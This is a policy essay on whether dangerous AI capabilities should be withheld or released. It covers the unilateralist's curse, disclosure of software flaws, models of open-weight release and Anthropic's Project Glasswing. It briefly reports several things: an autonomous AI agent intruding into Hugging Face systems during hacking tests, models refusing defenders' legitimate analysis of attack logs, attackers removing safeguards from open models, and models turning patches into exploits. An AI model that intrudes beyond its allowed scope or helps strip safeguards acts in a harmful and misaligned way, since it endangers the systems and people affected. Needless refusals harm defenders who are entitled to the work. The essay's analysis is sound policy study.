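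In July 2026 more than 1,000 people, including senior researchers at the leading AI companies, signed an open letter warning that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) wrote in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that most of them then went back to building more powerful models, as if "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice". This may be hypocrisy, but people who would stop if the others did, but don't trust them to, would behave the same way. A company can't solve that problem alone, though a government might if it can inspect all the companies and punish the ones that cheat.

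Claims of inevitability also benefit some of the people who make them. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the technology industry has used the story of a race with China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that such claims give governments an excuse to do nothing. The claims can still be true, and researchers have measured the short lag of open-weight models, though at a time when no agreement required the leading developers to hold back.

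### The unilateralist's curse

Keeping such an agreement gets harder as the number of parties grows, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom and colleagues call the problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that several scientists could each publish a dangerous discovery, that each cares only about the common good, and that publication would in fact do more harm than good. Their estimates of its value will vary, and one scientist who wrongly thinks it would do good is enough. If each has a probability p of making this mistake, and N scientists judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

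1 − (1 − p)^N

In the paper's main example, the true value of publishing is −1, and each scientist's estimate has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. So a scientist will think publishing is worthwhile if the error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time.

| Scientists who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
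| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

With 20 scientists, publication is almost certain, although on average 17 will oppose it. The calculation assumes they make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same faulty report, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of publication would stay closer to 16% however many scientists there were.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him. Austin reportedly expected that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

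The curse supports the first premise as a forecast, since a secret that many people hold will probably get out, but it is a poor reason for any of them to release it. Someone who is nearly alone in favouring release should suspect that their own estimate of its value contains the biggest error. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be when the true value is as likely to be positive as negative and varies about as much as the errors do. If only one person can act, they should do so on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, only on an estimate above 1.

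This extra caution works only if the others adopt it too. If one of the 20 scientists resolves never to publish and the other 19 carry on as before, the chance of publication falls only from 97% to 96%. The scientists therefore need a collective remedy, such as a vote or an institution they all defer to. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

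National laws can restrain people within a country, but the same problem arises between countries, because the most optimistic government may allow what the others forbid. The problem can also arise in reverse when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, because the government with the lowest opinion of the treaty can block it, even if that opinion is mistaken. The curse therefore makes secrets more likely to leak and also hinders agreement on how to keep them.

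One objection is that people who defied their peers have often turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues suggest two replies, neither of which is easy to test. People may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and scholars in past centuries may have been too deferential to authority, so that some rashness was useful then but would be less useful now.

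### Technologies that people have left alone

Grace argues more broadly against inevitability, saying that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Some of the technologies it has neglected or slowed would have been valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans a year. If no one seriously pursued such a large benefit for a decade, commercial pressure may be weaker than people assume. Grace's examples of deliberate restraint include geoengineering, the genetic modification of humans, and human cloning.

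Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method. Yet nobody has shown that a cloned human baby exists. Bans are only part of the reason. Many countries prohibit reproductive cloning, but the United Nations declaration against it isn't binding, and in the United States the House of Representatives twice passed a ban that the Senate did not pass. Most cloned animal embryos die and some of the survivors are ill, so a doctor who tried to clone a human would also risk a dead or disabled child and a ruined career, and few parents want a clone enough to accept the danger to the child.

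Restraint has been less complete with gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. One determined scientist had gone ahead, but editing babies did not become a routine service.

The ban on biological weapons has a worse record. Most countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Even so, no government now openly claims a right to such weapons, and no army has used them on a large scale since the Second World War. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the treaty, because biological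 weapons are also difficult to aim and can infect the attacker's own troops, and countries with nuclear weapons have less need of them.

The same uncertainty affects most cases of restraint. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because few have heard of the weapons that nobody built. People may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Some wouldn't have, or cost too much, and those cases are weak evidence of whether societies can give up something they badly want.

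Maas finds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, offered an uncertain reward and could not make money along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. Cloning fits this description fairly well, but encryption, which was immediately useful to almost everyone, does not fit it at all. AI resembles encryption because many companies are competing and they can sell each generation of models to pay for the next. The Verfassungsblog article itself concludes that these conditions are absent or weaker for AI.

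Grace answers that building dangerous AI may not be in the builder's interest either. If a system would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, they have no reason to build it unless they misjudge the danger. This is a good reply to the fear of a system that nobody can control. It doesn't help much with misuse, because a company can profit from a model that people use to hurt others.

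Restraint can also be a mistake. If a technology is worth having, a ban that holds for decades does more harm than one that people evade. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

### The dispute over restricting AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for containing AI. It recommends three kinds of barrier to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states.

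1. Compute security means knowing where every advanced AI chip is. Sellers would need licences and would have to report each resale, inspectors would check that the chips were where the records put them, and the chips themselves could detect that they had crossed a border and shut down.
2. Information security means protecting model weights and research secrets against hackers and disloyal employees.
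3. Model safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and checking customers' identities, so that a virologist, for instance, could get access that an anonymous user could not.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect any of these barriers to be perfect. They think it implausible that companies could keep secrets from a superpower, and expect that trying would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They therefore rely on several layers to make up for one another's gaps. If three independent layers each stopped 70% of attempts, fewer than 3% would get through. But this applies only to people who have to get through every layer, and someone who downloads an equally capable open-weight model bypasses the company's layers. They therefore also propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of models that match an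 expert virologist. They expect China to recognize the value of this, as the Soviet Union did with restricting nuclear materials, because neither side gains if terrorists get such a model.

Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, are more reluctant to restrict AI. They prefer measures that act closer to the harm, such as removing fake pornographic images from social media, because these interfere less with legitimate use. They consider restrictions on capabilities most warranted when the possible harm is especially large, when other measures alone would not be enough, and when a restriction can limit misuse without affecting many honest users. These conditions are sensible, and the cloning ban easily meets the last one because it inconveniences almost no one, but none of them concerns how long the restriction will last.

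The cost of imperfect containment is central to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case against nonproliferation in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that governments would need ever harsher measures to keep a restriction working, because the knowledge of how to build capable models is widespread and building them keeps getting cheaper. They also expect restrictions to leave the market to a few companies. Many applications would then depend on the same model, and an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit them all.

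Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the car. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, admires much of their work and grants that this view fits the economic evidence so far, but is not convinced. Cars, Thompson observes, did not turn themselves into fighter jets. AI systems that improve themselves could develop dangerous abilities faster than laws can adapt, and even their developers often don't know what a new model will be able to do. Thompson therefore sees a case for extraordinary rules that would stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. If nobody knows what a model can do until after it is trained, society can't prepare in advance, but holding back its release at least gives people time to find out.

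In their reply, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor give three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention. It acts on harms that are expected but not yet demonstrated. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses. And it bypasses normal government process, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

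By this standard, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor call chip export controls a modest intervention, and they think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders useful time. They fear escalation, because a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to capable closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of restriction to say where the restrictions would stop.

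Hendrycks and colleagues give part of an answer. They set a limit at expert-level virology, and they would rather make developers liable for catastrophic misuse than require licences. But the limit is fixed at one level of capability, so as AI gets cheaper, enforcing it could still require the escalation that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

Their own historical examples suggest that escalation isn't inevitable either. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also withdrew most of its controls on encryption. Both changes came only after years of argument.

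Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a restriction can collapse suddenly, and the invented example from earlier shows when that warning matters. Suppose that after two years someone publishes a free copy of the technology, and all 1,000 would-be misusers get it. Suppose also that society can prepare, which takes two years and halves the damage from then on.

| Policy | Damage over five years |
|---|---|
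| Neither | $5.0 billion |
| Preparation only | $3.5 billion |
| Restriction only | $3.1 billion |
| Both | $1.6 billion |

Ignoring the cost of the restriction, the best policy is to both restrict the technology and prepare for damage. But a government with a restriction in place may neglect to prepare. The country then suffers $3.1 billion of damage instead of $3.5 billion, and if the restriction costs honest users more than about $210 million a year while it lasts, the country would have done better to prepare and leave the technology unrestricted.

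A restriction on AI that lasts only a few months can still be worthwhile. If the free copy appeared after four months, the restriction would prevent only about $330 million of damage, but honest users would also go without the technology for only four months. The most it would be worth paying per year is a little under $1 billion, almost the same as for a two-year restriction. The cost of setting up the system, however, does not shrink with the length of the restriction. A licensing office takes time and money to build however briefly it is useful, and a government may keep its new powers after they have stopped working. Brief restrictions therefore make most sense when they need little setup, as when a company simply releases a model a few months later.

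Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have been poor at building resilience. Supporters and opponents of restriction already agree on measures such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but as of May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action on these in the United States. They blame an accumulation of vetoes and procedures, and argue that the country should fix this because it will need to make policy for later technologies too. If it doesn't, the realistic choice is between restriction and nothing. In the example, restriction is then clearly better until it fails, at which point the full damage begins.

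## Who is held up when a technology is withheld

Restrictions shut out honest users as well as dangerous ones, and under premise 2, some of those honest users would have used the technology for protection. A bank can use a description of a flaw in its software to repair the flaw, though a thief can also use it to get in. If the thief can find the flaw alone and the bank can't, keeping the description secret makes the bank less safe.

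### Publishing flaws in software

People who work in computer security have long faced this choice, and they usually publish. A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. The vendor then has a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a patch that repairs the flaw before the details become public, as Mosk (2026) explains in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

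*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives several reasons why disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. Many programs install patches automatically, and the owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once. Attackers might also have found the flaw without help, because software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. This last reason matters a lot. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* uses a game-theoretic model of vendors, users and a hacker, and finds that disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker could easily find unknown flaws anyway.

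How long the vendor should have is a harder question. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models it as a game between a public body, which sets the deadline, and a vendor, which decides when to release the patch. A long deadline leaves customers exposed to attackers who discover the flaw themselves, but with a short one, every attacker may learn of the flaw before a patch exists. A deadline also gives vendors a reason to hurry. They tend to patch more slowly than would be best for society, because they pay for the work and bear only part of their customers' losses.

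In an invented example, a vendor needs three months to patch a flaw, or one month if it spends an extra $1.5 million. While the flaw is secret, customers lose $1 million a month to attackers who have found it themselves. If the flaw becomes public before the patch is ready, they lose $10 million a month. The vendor has to compensate customers for a tenth of their losses.

| Deadline | When the vendor patches | Customers' losses plus cost of hurrying |
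|---|---|---|
| None | After three months | $3.0 million |
| Two months | After three months | $12.0 million |
| One month | After one month | $2.5 million |
| Half a month | After one month | $7.0 million |

With no deadline, the vendor won't spend $1.5 million to save its customers $2 million, because its own share of the saving is only $200,000. With a one-month deadline it will, because missing the deadline would add $2 million to the compensation. The two-month deadline is the worst of the four, because it exposes the customers for a month but costs the vendor too little to make it hurry.

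Even a patch that arrives on time protects only the people who install it. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal point out in *Network Security* that it also helps attackers target everyone else, because they can study the update to find the flaw. This used to take specialists weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could turn several published Firefox fixes into working attacks, the first in under an hour. Users had waited a median of 19 days for the updated browser. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could do much the same.

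The security expert Himanshu Anand also disputes the assumption that whoever reports a flaw is probably the only person who knows about it, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. These two changes create a conflict over the best deadline. Waiting is more dangerous if attackers will soon find a secret flaw anyway, but publishing before most people have installed the fix is also more dangerous if attackers can turn a published fix into an exploit within hours. Software is still the most favourable case for disclosure, but it now depends more on how quickly users update.

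### Knowledge that defenders can't use

The offence-defence balance also applies to single pieces of knowledge, since publishing one may help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse. To judge how much a publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers could use the knowledge and whether they would have discovered it or heard it from one another anyway. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money and unwritten know-how. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A scientific insight mostly helps experts who had narrowly missed it. Finished code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who couldn't afford to train one.

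Defenders also benefit from publication only if they did not already have the knowledge and can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere. The owners of a widely used program may learn a lot from outsiders, but an army has little to learn from them about its land mines, which is partly why it keeps their position secret.

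Whether withholding research holds up attackers more than defenders differs greatly between fields. Research on how to make a virus helps defenders less when nobody can make a vaccine, and there is still none for HIV. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's locks with ones that had no master key, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have been worse still, because centrifuge blueprints don't help anyone build better bunkers against a nuclear attack.

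Shevlane and Dafoe think AI often resembles these fields more than it resembles software. AI can imitate people, so many of its misuses exploit social habits. In one case criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. That habit is useful, and no one can patch it. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms, and attackers can train their own systems to evade the detector. The defenders are also often large internet companies with their own AI researchers, who would probably have discovered the same thing even if no one else had published it.

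They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the economic and scientific benefits of publishing, so they don't show that it is harmful overall. They also wrote before language models became good at finding flaws in software. Defenders can patch the flaws a model finds, so releasing a model might make software safer but telephone fraud worse.

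Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the familiar excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. This is clearly right for a government or a professional body, which can set such a rule, but less clearly right for a company that has no influence over its rivals. The model in the next part is written from that company's point of view, so a rival's release counts as one more way for people to get the technology.

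### How restriction can favour attackers

Commey models the decision of a laboratory that already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence. Three groups would use it.

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute if the laboratory shuts them out.
- Opportunistic adversaries misuse the model only if it is easy to get.
- Dispersed defenders are the many independent programmers and organisations that maintain and protect software. They look for a substitute too, often with less money and fewer contacts.

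Sophisticated adversaries and defenders each have an acquisition rate, which is the sum of the rates for all their routes to a substitute. Opportunists make so little effort that their rate is close to zero. Commey therefore treats their misuse as a continuing harm, which is small under restriction and jumps when anyone can download the model.

The laboratory can choose from four policies. Under controlled access, it keeps the weights and lets approved customers use the model on its servers. Under a defender-first policy, it gives selected defenders an early copy and publishes the weights later. Under the other two policies, it publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, but that many opportunists won't bother.

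For each policy, Commey adds up the benefits over time, then subtracts the harm and a one-off penalty for publishing something that cannot be withdrawn. The harm grows disproportionately as the adversaries' lead over the defenders grows. The paper discounts later effects at ρ = 0.35 per year, so an effect a year away counts for about 70% as much as the same effect today.

To see whom controlled access favours, it is enough to work out how much use each group gets of the technology while the laboratory withholds it. A group that has it from the start gets 1/ρ, or 2.86, discounted years of use. A group that has to wait gets less. Discounting works like a constant risk, with a rate of ρ, that everything ends, so the group gets something only if it obtains the technology before the end. When two independent events have rates λ and ρ, the first one happens sooner with probability λ/(λ + ρ). If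 the group does get the technology in time, it can expect to use it for 1/ρ years. Its average discounted use is therefore

A = λ/(λ + ρ) × 1/ρ

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Dispersed defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance λ/(λ + ρ) | 73% | 67% |
| Discounted years of use under restriction | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| Discounted years lost through restriction | 0.77 | 0.95 |

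For any discount rate ρ, λ/(λ + ρ) rises with the acquisition rate λ. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more use of the technology than defenders, on average, if and only if adversaries have the higher acquisition rate. With the rates in the table, defenders still get the technology first 42% of the time.

The advantage is also modest, at a little over two discounted months. Restriction delays both groups, and the adversaries lose more than nine discounted months of use. This may suit a government that mainly wants to keep a weapon from its enemies for as long as possible, but it is a poor choice if the defenders would have used the extra time to close off most attacks.

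### How much release adds by a given date

A government may care more about one date, such as an election or the opening of a new power station. Without release, the chance that a group still lacks the technology after t years is e^(−λt). Release reduces that chance to zero. If the technology adds an amount q to the group's capability, release therefore adds on average

q × e^(−λt)

The slower group gains more from release, because it was less likely to have the technology already. With the rates in the table and q = 1 for both groups, release adds 0.50 to the defenders' probability of having the technology after one year and 0.39 to the adversaries'.

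The mathematics also allows the defenders to be the faster group. In Commey's counterexample, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5. After one year, release adds 0.819 to the adversaries' access and 0.223 to the defenders', because most of the defenders would have had a substitute by then without it. This could describe a threat to a large internet company with its own AI researchers, the kind of defender that Shevlane and Dafoe expect to discover things for itself.

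The technology may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey gives a case where the adversaries acquire it four times as fast as the defenders, with rates of 2 and 0.5, but get five times as much out of it. Release then adds slightly more to the adversaries, 0.677 against 0.607. With the paper's baseline values for q, 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, release adds more to the adversaries at any date within about seven months and more to the defenders after that, leaving aside the extra protection from having many defenders at work. Two reviewers using the same numbers could therefore disagree about whom release favours if one looks six months ahead and the other looks two years ahead.

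### Reasons to restrict anyway

Release may do more harm than good even if sophisticated adversaries have the advantage under restriction, mainly because of opportunists. They have almost no other way to get the technology, so release gives them nearly its full capability. Suppose a unit of capability prevents $1 million of damage in the defenders' hands and does $1 million of damage in the sophisticated adversaries' hands, but only $200,000 in the opportunists'. With the baseline rates and equal usefulness, release prevents about $500,000 of damage after a year. It causes about $390,000 through the sophisticated adversaries and another $200,000 through the opportunists, for a net harm of about $90,000.

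For ordinary hacking, though, opportunists may already have all they need. A 2026 commentary in Lawfare describes an attacker who gave vague, unskilled instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and left the models to work out the rest. According to the commentary, that attacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, which runs on the user's own computer and has safeguards that are easy to remove. Withholding the newest model wouldn't delay such a person's ordinary hacking, but it would keep them from doing things the older models can't.

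Release also can't be undone, which is a reason against it even if the most dangerous adversary already has an equivalent model. In that case, restriction doesn't hinder the adversary and deprives defenders of the model, but Commey shows that it can still be justified if it prevents enough misuse by others or a large enough irreversible loss. At a discount rate of 0.35, release would need a net gain of $3.5 billion every year to offset an expected one-time loss of $10 billion.

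Controlled access has its own risks. Someone may hack the provider, a single failure may cut off everyone who depends on it, or a government may use it for surveillance or censorship. A company that sells access also has a reason to prefer restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company that wants programmers everywhere to build on its model is biased toward open release, since other people bear most of the damage.

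With the paper's baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, controlled access is clearly worse, and release with minimal restrictions is worst. So even with these numbers, the adversaries' faster rate doesn't make immediate release the best choice.

### The best policy in 2,048 settings

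Commey then varied thirteen inputs at once, including the acquisition rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the harm from irreversible release. Each of the four policies was best in some of the 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Share of settings in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, open weights later | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
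| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

In more than 80% of the settings, the best policy ends with the weights being public. No one knows how likely each setting is, so these percentages aren't probabilities. They are more useful for finding which inputs matter. The next table divides the range of an input into quarters and gives the share of settings in which controlled access won.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
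|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' acquisition rate relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-off losses from the controlled system itself | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Adversaries who get the technology sooner weaken the case for control, as premise 2 would suggest, but the amount of opportunistic misuse matters far more. Someone who argues for release only on the ground that spies and criminal gangs will get the technology anyway ignores that amount, which is the most important number in the table.

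The results also depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. When Commey narrowed them, controlled access won in only 7.7% of settings. With wider ranges it won in 32.3%, almost as often as open weights with safeguards, at 33.4%. One likely reason is how the model treats benefits. In the baseline, open weights with safeguards bring more than four times the yearly benefit of controlled access, through advantages such as privacy, competition and local control. Only the widest ranges allow that gap to close, and none allows controlled access to bring the greater benefit. Commey calls this ordering of benefits the most consequential structural assumption in the model. A reader who doubts it has reason to give the 43.6% little weight.

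The other inputs are illustrative too, like the adversaries' acquisition rate. Nobody has measured how long small defenders take to get an adequate substitute either, or how much damage opportunists would do if release made misuse easy. The lag of open-weight models is a poor estimate of the small defenders' delay because it measures only how long a comparable model takes to become available, and a small hospital may need much longer than a criminal gang to put that model to use.

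### Two cases from 2026

Project Glasswing provides the closest thing to a measurement of who is held up. In April 2026 Anthropic gave twelve large American organisations, itself included, early access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. IBM joined in May. Anthropic's terms excluded Chinese and Russian companies, and the independent researchers who hunt for flaws for pay didn't get access either. Mosk used public records of software flaws to compare the thirteen participants with Chinese technology companies before and after the launch.

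Relative to the Chinese companies, the participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 a month for each participant. Vendors took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, and Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional ones. The number of exploited flaws in the participants' products didn't change compared with large companies outside China that also lacked access, but exploitation is so rare that this result rules out only a doubling, not a smaller increase.

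So companies that were left out missed out on a good deal of protection, assuming they would have used the model as well as the participants did. Some of the benefit reached them indirectly. Independent researchers who had worked only on the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other vendors outside China. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend, but the researchers seem to have moved to software where they didn't have to compete with Mythos.

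The comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose the participants, and the Chinese companies are smaller, follow different disclosure rules and had their own AI tools. It also can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, because attackers didn't have it either. It isn't always possible to help a defender without helping a potential attacker. Chinese rules require vendors to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, so a flaw Huawei found with Mythos would have reached the Chinese government almost at once.

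In the other case, defenders had access to commercial models but couldn't use them. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its internal tests of hacking ability. According to Commey, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

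No one has measured how much time defenders lose to the refusals, or how often they run into them. Hugging Face itself recommended that companies keep the safeguards on their hosted models, and that defenders have a vetted model of their own ready for such emergencies. Commey adds that a provider could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity it has checked, and log everything they do. Either arrangement would spare those defenders the delay without giving opportunists anything to download.

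## Using a delay to prepare defences

Withholding a technology gives defenders time to prepare, and Premise 3 is that preparation can greatly reduce the harm. A hospital that makes no changes during the delay will be no safer at the end of it. Car makers had decades to make their cars safer, but defenders against hackers may have only months.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner wants governments and companies to use the adaptation buffer, the time before an expected capability becomes widely available, for large projects. For computer security, these include teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what attacks to expect, building the best new models into widely used defensive software before attackers have such models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, they include stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier and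 developing drugs that work against many viruses. Much of this work requires no AI. Toner claims no expertise in either field and offers the list as a sketch.

There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to postpone its end by keeping new models private for a while, as the leading American companies mostly do already. The other is to learn earlier what capabilities are coming. Toner's example is the uplift trial, in which a company measures how much its model helps people make a biological weapon. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, so Toner thought this buffer had already begun.

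Suppose a company finishes a dangerous model in January, and someone publishes an equally capable one in July. If nobody expected the first model, the buffer is six months. If trials on an earlier model had given clear warning the previous October, the buffer is nine months. If governments also persuade the publisher to wait from July until October, it is a year.

These two kinds of extra time have different uses. Before the model exists, nobody can use it to search for flaws, but an electricity company can make backups, train its staff and rehearse a recovery. Once the model exists, delaying its release lets selected defenders use it to find and repair the flaws that attackers would otherwise find with it. Forecasting also avoids the drawbacks in premise 2, because it keeps nothing from honest users. But forecasts can be wrong, and a manager may hesitate to spend heavily on a threat that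 so far exists only in an AI company's test results.

An adaptation buffer uses containment to give people time for damage control, so a restriction is worth roughly as much as the preparation people do while it lasts. This also suggests when to end the restriction. Commey would tie early access for defenders to milestones, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not otherwise install them. If the defenders miss the milestones, or a foreign company publishes a comparable model, the developer should reconsider the arrangement.

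Toner acknowledges that this may fail. The buffer may be too short, or the operators of critical infrastructure may find it too hard to change how they work. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several threats may also arrive at once. Toner limits the argument to people misusing AI, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

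Some people argue that defenders could stay ahead indefinitely by always using a newer model than the attackers have. Toner expects this to work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of the preparation. If a better model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, the hospital still has to install the update.

### The chance of a head start

Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders have protection in place before adversaries obtain the technology and before the developer releases it to everyone. Let m be the deployment rate, the chance per year that a defender with early access finishes installing the protection. Let s be the adversaries' acquisition rate, and t the length in years of the window before public release. If m and s are constant and the two events are independent, the chance is

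m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversaries if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. We can multiply them because, when rates are constant, which side finishes first is independent of when it finishes.

With Commey's baseline rates of m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, defenders need nearly five months on average and adversaries a little over a year. If the window lasts six months, the chance that defenders finish first within it is 0.72 × 0.82, or about 60%. Adversaries finish first in 23% of cases, and in the rest neither side has finished when the release makes the technology available to everyone.

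Commey also gives a case in which the window is nearly useless. The defenders need two years on average (m = 0.5), the adversaries need three months (s = 4), and the window lasts a year, so the chance of a head start is about 0.11. Extending the window hardly helps, because even if it never closed, the defenders would get a head start only one time in nine.

| Length of window | Chance with m = 2.5, s = 0.95 | Chance with m = 0.5, s = 4 |
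|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 7.5% |
| 6 months | 60% | 9.9% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11.0% |
| 2 years | 72% | 11.1% |
| No limit | 72% | 11.1% |

Speeding up the defenders works better than giving them more time. In the first case, doubling the window from six months to a year raises the chance from 60% to 70%, while doubling the deployment rate raises it to 80%. This holds for any rates, because doubling m alone helps only the defenders, while doubling the window has the same effect as doubling both m and s. Postponing a release may still be much cheaper than making thousands of organisations work twice as fast.

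The formula describes one typical defender, but attackers can target the slowest. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each deploy protection independently at a rate of 2.5 per year. The average hospital finishes in under five months, but about 290 are still unprotected after six months, and the last one finishes after about three years on average. A delay that suits the typical hospital is therefore far too short for the slowest ones, and waiting for all of them would keep the technology from everyone else for years.

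The formula is too pessimistic in one respect. It counts only defenders who finish before criminals get the technology, but a hospital that installs its protection a week later still avoids every attack after that. Finishing late matters most when the first attack does most of the damage.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began the largest known attempt to use such a window on 7 April 2026. It gave access to Mythos Preview to twelve large organisations at the launch and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security. It had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available.

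In the weeks before the launch, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The third was a set of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. The programs' maintainers had already patched all three. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic fingerprint, so that it could later prove what it had known without revealing the details before then.

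By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not give the number repaired, and describes checking, reporting and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. Anthropic planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them.

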